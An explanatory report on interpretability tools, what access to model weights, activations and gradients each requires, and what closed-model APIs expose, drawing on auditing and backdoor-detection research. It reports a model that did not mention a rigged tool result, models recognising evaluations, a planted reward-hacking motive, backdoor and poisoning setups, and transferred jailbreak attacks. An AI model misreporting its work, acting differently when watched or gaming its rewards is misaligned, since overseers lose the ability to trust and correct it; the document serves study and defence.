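# Access to Model Internals: What Interpretability Tools Require and Who Can Use Them

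## What a model's internals are and what counts as access

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, everything between input and output is numbers. The weights are the numbers set during training. They define the model, and anyone with a copy can run, study and alter it. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. Most interpretability methods read or change the weights or the activations. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developers of the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep those models' weights on their own servers. Such models are called closed, and outside researchers mostly study them by sending in text and reading the output.

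*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt asked the model to use a code tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The instructions told the model that the user could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The answer was correct, but a user would have thought that the tool had confirmed it.

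On a common definition, a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, adopts this definition. Whether the model was lying therefore depends on what it represented internally as it wrote. An outside researcher who set the same trap through Anthropic's public interface could rerun the prompt, reword it, or ask the model whether it had misreported the tool, but would only get more text from the model whose honesty is in doubt.

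Anthropic's staff could record the model's activations, and they fed these to a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that learn to turn an activation into a written description and the description back into the activation. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and had used that earlier result when it answered. References to deception appeared at the answer itself but not in the words leading up to it, so the staff concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Because such descriptions often get details wrong and sometimes include invented ones, the staff also used a second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. This confirmed where the 491 came from but did not test intent, so the conclusion that the model had not planned to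 deceive still depends on where the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict one token at a time. Suppose a model has written "The answer is" and must now produce a number.

The model first looks up the token "is" in a table that gives every token in its vocabulary a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's embedding. The table is part of the weights, and the model's working copy of the list is the first activation. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text (here perhaps the tool's 492, or the 491 that the model computed while processing the problem), and a second step that transforms the information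 at the current position. Each step adds its result to the running list, which researchers call the residual stream. The weights determine what each step adds, and every intermediate state of the list is an activation.

After the last layer the model multiplies the list by another table of weights and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula converts them into probabilities, and the log-probability of token i is its own logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens:

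log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits but lose their absolute level. Researchers can also apply the last table of weights to the running list of activations halfway up the stack, to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, requires access to both an activation and part of the weights.

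This process produces gradients only if someone asks for them. To compute them, a researcher picks a quantity, such as the logit of 491 minus the logit of 492, and works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each activation or weight would change it. Developers do this constantly during training but have no reason to do it when serving customers.

A paying customer sees the tokens. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities for the output, and many let the customer adjust how the software uses the probabilities to pick each token. The activations exist briefly on the developer's servers, and the customer never receives them. Some interfaces show the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text is also output, produced token by token, and it can omit or misstate information carried in the activations.

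### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for degrees of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues applied them to outside audits of AI systems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and the present debate over what access auditors should get largely dates from that paper. They define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as embeddings, some activations or the sampling probabilities. White-box access covers the full system, including weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new data.

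They added two terms. "De facto white-box" access lets a user run any computation on the model without being able to copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access is access to information about the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and the developer's own test results. In their table of audit techniques, full white-box access differs from de facto access only in allowing the user to copy the weights. Interpretability researchers can run any computation they want under both, so "white-box" can reasonably cover the two, with possession of the weights treated separately.

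When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of leading systems had been black-box, with at most some limited documentation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes much the same division two years later, with outside researchers often confined to queries while internal teams may see everything. Casper and colleagues object that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A black-box test can therefore prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions it can never prove that there is none. A backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that an attacker planted during training, may go undetected through any number of ordinary tests. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the guesses can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying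 flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, since language models' explanations often fail to match the reasoning that produced the answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adds that when a model gets a question wrong, the output alone does not show whether it lacked the answer or was concealing it.

According to them, white-box access helps in several ways. An auditor looking for an input that defeats a safeguard can use gradients to see which changes to the input would help most, while a black-box auditor has to search by trial and error. Researchers used gradients from an openly available model to compute several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on those closed models. Fine-tuning, sometimes on a small number of examples, can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed, so an auditor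 who can fine-tune a model can check whether they remain. Training data and internal test results help auditors trace a problem to its source and see where the developer has not yet looked.

The argument seems weaker on interpretability. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, an auditor would have strong evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. The inference is valid, but classifiers will rarely fail in this way, because a model that has just read "I am a conservative" very probably represents that fact in its activations whether or not it goes on to flatter the user. An auditor who finds it there has therefore learned little about sycophancy. Casper and colleagues also call these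 methods imperfect and describe white-box access as necessary but not sufficient for rigour.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests classifiers that read activations, describes direct comparisons between such classifiers and black-box monitors as mixed. Cooney, Africa and Irving conclude that no current lie detector, whatever its input, supports high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. Researchers therefore disagree about what access auditors need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites some who consider black-box access a necessary minimum, some who consider it insufficient, and some who think the answer depends on the research.

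### Access, information and time

"Grey-box" varies in meaning more than the other terms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents caused by AI systems, uses it for access to server logs, prompts and records of tool use, without any view of the internals. In that sense, a company that runs another firm's model has grey-box access even if it has never seen an activation.

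*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe access more exactly. It distinguishes how deeply an evaluator can get into the model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. It combines these into three access levels, which it matches to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

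| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; chain of thought; checkpoints (copies saved during training); a version without refusal training; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
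| Information | System prompt; outline of the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; assertions about internal tests | How the developer ran its tests; tool and sampling settings | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

For interpretability, the important distinction is between AL2 and AL3. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 grey-box. Their general description of grey-box access includes observing activations, but their list for AL2 does not. An evaluator with everything on that list could fine-tune the model but could not run a probe, a small classifier that detects some property in the activations. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, include fine-tuning only in white-box access. So if a developer says it gave an evaluator "grey-box access"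 without listing the signals, readers learn little about what the evaluator could do.

The three aspects affect one another. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous one-token reply with probability 0.001. An evaluator who can only sample will see it about once in a thousand tries and needs many thousands to estimate the rate well. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can read the value, about −6.9, after one query. Deeper access can therefore make up for a short schedule. But a short schedule can also leave too little time to use deeper access, because white-box methods take time to set up, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Information does not replace access. Charnock and colleagues expect some backdoors to remain very hard to find by queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

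They describe AL2 as feasible for developers and AL3 as experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied only on what companies and evaluators had published.

### Holding, running, being told

A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can record any activation, alter any weight, and repeat the experiment years later on the same model. The work needs no one's approval, and no one can withdraw the model. Dingeto worked this way, mainly on Google's gemma-2-9b. A download may not include the training data or the developer's test results, so a researcher can have complete white-box access but very little outside-the-box information.

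Researchers can also run computations remotely, with the developer keeping the weights and carrying out the operations they request. Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, where customers changed the model's weights without receiving them. An interface could in principle return activations or gradients in the same way, although some of these numbers would help an outsider reconstruct the weights. Researchers depend on the developer to permit the operations they need and to keep that version of the model available.

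Most people only receive results that someone else computed. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. In its automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that the model thought it was being tested, and in most of these turns the signs appeared only in the activations. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. A reader of the card cannot rerun the measurement, try a different detector or examine the ambiguous turns. In November, Anthropic reported a related figure of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the wording left the true prevalence unclear, and outsiders have little means of determining it themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained autoencoders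 for several open models. Others can test the method on those models but cannot use the release to check what Anthropic found in Claude.

### Reading and changing

Access to internals can also be read-only. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation x at the end of each option. On questions that a model was known to answer correctly, Dingeto averaged the difference between the activation for the right option and those for the wrong ones, which gave a direction w. To predict the right answer to a new question, Dingeto scored each option by the inner product x·w and took the option with the highest score. Across eight models instructed to answer falsely, this method picked out the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance would give 0.25.

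That result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Dingeto added a multiple of the same direction to the activations of a wrong option during the run, replacing x with x + αw. Gemma-2-9b then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% with random directions. The effect is modest, but it is evidence that the direction plays some part in producing the answer. Interpretability researchers call this kind of intervention steering. It affects only one run, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore affects every later run.

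A developer could let an evaluator read activations by handing over a file of recordings. Steering requires control of the computation as the model runs, so Charnock and colleagues class viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. Anthropic's staff had this control over an early version of Mythos Preview. When they suppressed directions associated with being tested, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in their automated audits rose moderately. An evaluator with only a file of activations might have detected the model's awareness of being tested, but could not have run the experiment that measured its effect on behaviour.

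## What each interpretability method needs in order to run

Several standard interpretability methods need only a file of activations recorded while the model ran on suitable text. Other methods change an activation during a run, work backwards through the layers, or start from the weights. In the formulas below, h is the activation at one layer and one token.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

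To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, say a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and records h at the same layer at the end of each. The probe itself is a list of numbers w, as long as h, and one further number b:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the true statements and close to 0 on the false ones, and the researcher then checks the probe on new statements. This requires a set of labels and read access to one layer. Dingeto's direction was a simpler version that used an average difference instead of a trained w. A probe can only learn a distinction that matches its labels, which may not be the intended one. If the true statements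 happen to be longer than the false ones, the probe may be detecting length.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites h as a much longer list f of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token, and then rebuilds h from f:

f = ReLU(Eh + b₁)

ĥ = Df + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The output for a new activation is then a short list of labelled features and their strengths.

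Training a sparse autoencoder takes a great many recordings from a single layer, and the choice of text matters. According to *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a LessWrong post, a sparse autoencoder for a chat model is poor at finding features related to refusal if its training data came from the base model. Read access is therefore less useful if the developer chooses the text.

Probes and sparse autoencoders apply simple, mostly linear operations to an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that this makes these methods less likely to report things that are not there. The methods' simplicity may also cause them to miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

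### Tools that turn activations into text

Language models can also read activations. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) take a question in ordinary language and one or more activations from varying layers of the model under study, then write an answer. To train them, researchers pair activations with questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the researcher could have read the text instead. The paper feeds in activations from several layers and token positions to reduce these problems.

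The question can cause an oracle to answer wrongly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues slightly reworded their questions, their oracles' scores shifted by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up rationale about memorable brand names.

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic's staff used in the case of the misreported tool result, takes no question. It has two halves. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and software inserts h in place of that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description z, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor reads z and estimates the original activation. Training minimises the average error of that estimate:

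L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate and E stands for an average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score reconstructions by the share of the variation in activations they capture, where guessing the average activation every time scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Preliminary training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score went up.

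Building a natural language autoencoder requires much more access to the model under study than using one. Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of that model, though the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one it reads. The builder therefore needs the model's weights or help from someone who has them. A user needs one activation from the right layer. Neuronpedia (2026) runs these autoencoders for open models on a website, where visitors don't have to handle the activations themselves.

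An evaluator needs access to the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model they knew had a planted motive to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned those scoring errors. Descriptions from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the errors. An evaluator who can access only one fixed layer could miss something for that reason alone.

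### Steering and patching

The formula for steering, in this notation, is:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α the strength. A common way to find v is to run two prompts that differ only in one property and subtract one activation from the other. Anthropic's staff did this with a prompt that described the situation as a test and a matched control. They added the difference at every layer of Claude Opus 4.6, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation size, which was usually small enough to keep the text coherent. A direction can also come from a probe, a column of a sparse autoencoder's table D, or an edited description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited description when Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the verbalizer's description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and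 steered with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

Steering requires at least an interface that accepts a vector, a strength and a layer, and returns the model's text. Users who have not been given a vector also need read access to find one.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. It tests which parts of a model carry the information that decides an answer. Take a toy model that completes two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (run A) and "The Colosseum is in" (run B). It has two attention heads, each of which writes a single number, a and c. A later step computes m = max(0, a − c). The logit of "France" is a + m and the logit of "Italy" is 2c. The quantity to watch is the logit difference:

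LD = logit(France) − logit(Italy)

The researcher runs A and records a = 3 and c = 1, then runs B and records a = 1 and c = 2. The researcher then repeats run B twice, each time replacing one head's number with its value from run A.

| Run | a | c | m | France | Italy | LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Eiffel Tower | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B, Colosseum | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| B with a from A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
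| B with c from A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The effect of a patch is the change in logit difference, and dividing it by the gap between the two original runs puts it on a common scale:

share = (LD patched − LD of B) / (LD of A − LD of B)

This is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 50%, for the first head and (−1 + 3) / 6, or 33%, for the second. Copying both numbers would turn run B into run A and give 100%, but the separate shares sum to only 83%. The remaining 17% comes from m, which depends on both heads at once.

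In a real model, the researcher does the same with the output of a head or the whole of h at one layer and token. Patching requires reading activations from one run and writing them into another. Log-probabilities are enough to compute the logit difference. A patch that changes nothing is weak evidence, since the researcher may have patched the wrong place. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation outright in the rhyme experiment, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement at a layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning consistently produced "mouse".

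### Gradients and attribution graphs

Patching takes a separate run for every component, and large models have a great many. Gradients give an estimate for all of them from one pass backwards through the model:

estimated effect of a = (a in run A − a in run B) × ∂LD/∂a

The last factor is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a. In run B of the toy model, m is zero and stays at zero under small changes, so the gradient is 1 for a and −2 for c. The estimate for the second head is (1 − 2) × (−2) = 2, which matches the patch. For the first head it is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2, while the patch gave 3. The estimate is too low because a large enough rise in a switches m on, and the gradient doesn't reflect this. Careful researchers therefore use gradients to find promising components and then patch those. The same calculation on the input embeddings shows which words of a prompt had the most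 influence. In each case someone with access to the weights has to run the backward pass, but the user needs only the resulting numbers.

Attribution graphs combine gradients with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation that it reads. The transcoder instead imitates the MLPs, which are the second of the two steps in each layer of a transformer. At layer l it reads the residual stream xₗ and computes features, and the features of that layer and all earlier ones together predict the MLP's output:

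fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ f₁ + D₂,ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ fₗ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss is again a squared error plus a penalty on active features, now summed over all layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it. The resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

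To study a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back in, so that the outputs match exactly, and hold the attention patterns and the normalisation steps fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = f(s) × w(s→t)

where f(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is a gradient from a backward pass. Even short prompts can produce millions of links, so software prunes the graph. With the default settings this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote the word's first letter. It cannot explain why attention moved information from one word to another, since the method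 holds attention fixed.

The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output by different means than the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction, and found that other features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. The full procedure needs bulk recordings from every layer, a modified backward pass, and write access for the checks, so whoever controls the weights must grant more access for it than for any other method that runs the model.

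### Comparing two checkpoints

Researchers compare checkpoints to find out what a stretch of training changed. They can compare outputs, activations or weights.

For weights, the starting point is the difference between the same table of numbers before and after training, ΔW = W₁ − W₀. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this difference into simple parts and orders them by size:

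ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction along which training changed the table's output, and s is the size of the change. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies this to fine-tuned models without using their training data. The LessWrong post mentioned above summarises the same work and reports that the directions with the largest changes correspond to behaviours the fine-tuning introduced. Once the directions have been found from both sets of weights, software can watch for activations that line up with them, which requires access only to the activations.

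Comparing two models' activations requires running both models on the same text. One approach trains a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both models at once, which needs around 100 million paired tokens according to Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's own method computes a fixed statistic on the differences between the models' weights. In models of a few hundred million parameters, it identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors that the paper counts.

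Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared weights and outputs on the same models. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight Google model with about 270 million parameters, to write code for web requests, and planted a backdoor in some copies. If the prompt contained a secret phrase, the code sent its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address the task had asked for.

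A script turned each weight difference into one page of text. It took the 16 largest directions u from every table that writes to the residual stream, scored each against the whole vocabulary, and listed the tokens that lined up best. This is the logit lens applied to a change in the weights. The script also fed the embeddings of 115 tokens from example answers through the last layer's MLP, before and after fine-tuning, and made a second list of the tokens the change promoted. One row on a backdoored copy's page showed that fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This did not appear for any of the 22 clean copies made for comparison. A reader cannot find the secret phrase from the page, because the script never runs the model on text or tests a condition.

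Bulut gave the pages to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a note on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies, correctly described the change in each, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean copies. A short rule-based script reading the same pages also caught 40, but with 26 false alarms. Astra missed all 12 copies whose backdoor changed a single character of the address. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-on tables that modify a model. The adapters left the last MLP unchanged, so the second list was empty.

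To compare outputs, Bulut ran both models on six example tasks with their reference answers and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned copy made at least twice as likely. This took twelve runs and did not require knowing the secret phrase. From these lists, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored copies and 41 of the 48 adapters. The difference from the weight-based results is not statistically significant for the 47 copies but is large for the adapters. For this backdoor, an auditor with detailed probabilities from both checkpoints would therefore have done at least as well as one with the weights. The backdoor changed the probabilities even without its trigger, but other backdoors may not.

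### Reading weights without running the model

Activation methods, like black-box tests, can miss a backdoor because someone must first choose an input, which may not contain the trigger (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026, *Weight Oracles*). The weights do not depend on the input. Kabra and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the raw weights of other networks. Its training examples had harmless oddities and no backdoors, but it still separated backdoored networks from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for one type of attack and 0.81 across four types. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. At the setting that caught 94% of the first type, the model also flagged 20% of clean networks. The networks had about 2,000 parameters each.

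In November 2026 several groups tried using general-purpose models to read a network's weights, a task that no one had trained the models for, as far as outsiders can tell. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game, and Astra named the game without using tools. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post mixes different techniques. Astra read raw weights only for small networks and used Python for the experiments on language models. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that three lines of code turn a game network's first layer into a heatmap in which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

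*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, supports both objections. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were using real information in the weights. But on networks for three new games, Astra mostly recovered where things are and missed how the game works. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it.

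Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split with Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model correctly inferred that one network had stopped after about three training updates, but it mistook a network that classified satellite photos with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on pictures of animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small images, Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged together. However, it named them in the standard order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. These were mostly single runs, but they suggest that correctly naming a well-known dataset is little evidence of how much of the network a model understood.

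Goworek and colleagues also ran the tests closest to an audit. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters, some of them on poisoned data that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as plain text and asked it to find the poisoned one. Astra could read and write files but not run code. When the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, it chose correctly in all 10 runs. When they appeared only in extra training at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six.

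Astra never found the keyword or the behaviour, and even when it chose correctly, its reasons were wrong. In the model poisoned throughout, a few special tokens that are rare in normal text had well-trained embeddings, while in the clean model those embeddings looked untrained. Astra took these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the attack drew from the whole vocabulary. An attack that produced ordinary words would probably not leave this trace. In the other poisoned model, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

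They also tried adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model with 0.8 billion parameters. Two adapters gave the model a malicious personality (one always lied, the other ran a scam), and two gave it a harmless one. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they reused the same four adapters. When the bad adapter instead contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, choosing correctly in 13 of 32 runs at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than Astra, chose correctly in 23 of the 28 runs it finished on the easiest task, but did no better than chance on the model poisoned at the end or on the malicious personalities.

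In all these tests Astra knew that one of the two models was bad, which helps a great deal. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a frontier model with code tools picked out the backdoored copy of Gemma 3 270M in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored copies when it judged each copy alone. An auditor of a new model will seldom have a clean copy to compare it with.

Model size is the other obstacle. The largest model Bulut tested had 1 billion parameters, and that was in a small follow-up where a script had already summarized the weights in a page. Bulut also mentions work on models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, but in that work the auditing models could run the suspect model as well as read it. For comparison, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters.

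### Which methods need the weights themselves

Only weight comparison, raw weight reading and training a natural language autoencoder require the weights themselves. Probes, sparse autoencoders and already trained activation-to-text tools need only activations. Steering, patching and computing gradients require someone to run the model in a particular way, but the user doesn't need a copy of it.

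At least one remote interface has returned activations from a very large model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by an entrant, describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, in which three versions of DeepSeek-V3 contained hidden backdoors. The organisers offered the full weights and an interface for chat and activations.

The last column of the table describes what is technically possible. "Developer must run it" means the outsider would receive a result, such as Bulut's one-page summary, and would have to trust the computation behind it.

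| Method | Signal needed | Read or write | Layers | Could a remote interface supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with labels for training | Read | One | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations in bulk | Read | One | Yes |
| Activation oracle, already trained | One or more activations | Read | One or several | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder, already trained | One activation | Read | One | Yes |
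| Training a natural language autoencoder | Weights and bulk activations | Read | One | Developer must run it |
| Steering | Control of activations during a run | Write; read to find the direction | One or many | Yes, if it accepts vectors |
| Activation patching | Activations from one run, control of another, log-probabilities | Both | Usually one at a time | Yes, if it accepts replacements |
| Gradient attribution | Activations and gradients | Read | Any number | Yes, if it runs backward passes |
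| Attribution graph | Bulk activations and gradients | Read; write for the checks | All | Yes, if it allows custom backward passes |
| Checkpoint comparison, outputs | Detailed log-probabilities from both models | Read | None | Yes, while both checkpoints stay available |
| Checkpoint comparison, activations | Activations from both models on the same text | Read | One or more | Yes, while both checkpoints stay available |
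| Checkpoint comparison, weights | Both sets of weights | Read | Selected or all | Developer must run it |
| Raw weight reading | Weights | Read | Selected or all | Developer must run it |

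## What can be learned through an ordinary API, and where it stops

Most outsiders reach a closed model through its API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets a program send text to the model and get a reply. None of the methods in the table above work with text alone. Even the least demanding, which compares the outputs of two checkpoints, needs detailed log-probabilities, and the newest models mostly don't return them.

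### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

The table shows what a customer could get in early December 2026, besides the text of the answer.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | Google, Gemini 3 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Summary on request | Summary on request | Summary on request |
| Log-probabilities | No | None in the documented responses | No |
| Fine-tuning | Closing; no new jobs after 6 January 2027 | Some, through Amazon | Some, through Google's cloud service |

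According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for its current models, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a second model. The reply also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which customers cannot read but send back to continue a conversation. Some Claude models may refuse if a customer asks them to write out their reasoning in the answer instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, in which some customers must be verified before they can get summaries. Customers pay for the hidden reasoning and can see its length, which in one of OpenAI's examples was 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series also provide only summaries.

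Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to an older version of its *extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could ask the sales team. OpenAI has hidden the raw text since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, partly for competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison took this to mean stopping rivals from training on the text. He thought hiding the reasoning was a big step backwards for people who build on these models.

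Google and OpenAI have also stopped providing log-probabilities for some newer models. When Google added them to its cloud service in July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether the missing support was a bug and was told that it was intended. OpenAI's older gpt-4.1-nano returned the 20 most likely tokens in an example posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra mentions no change.

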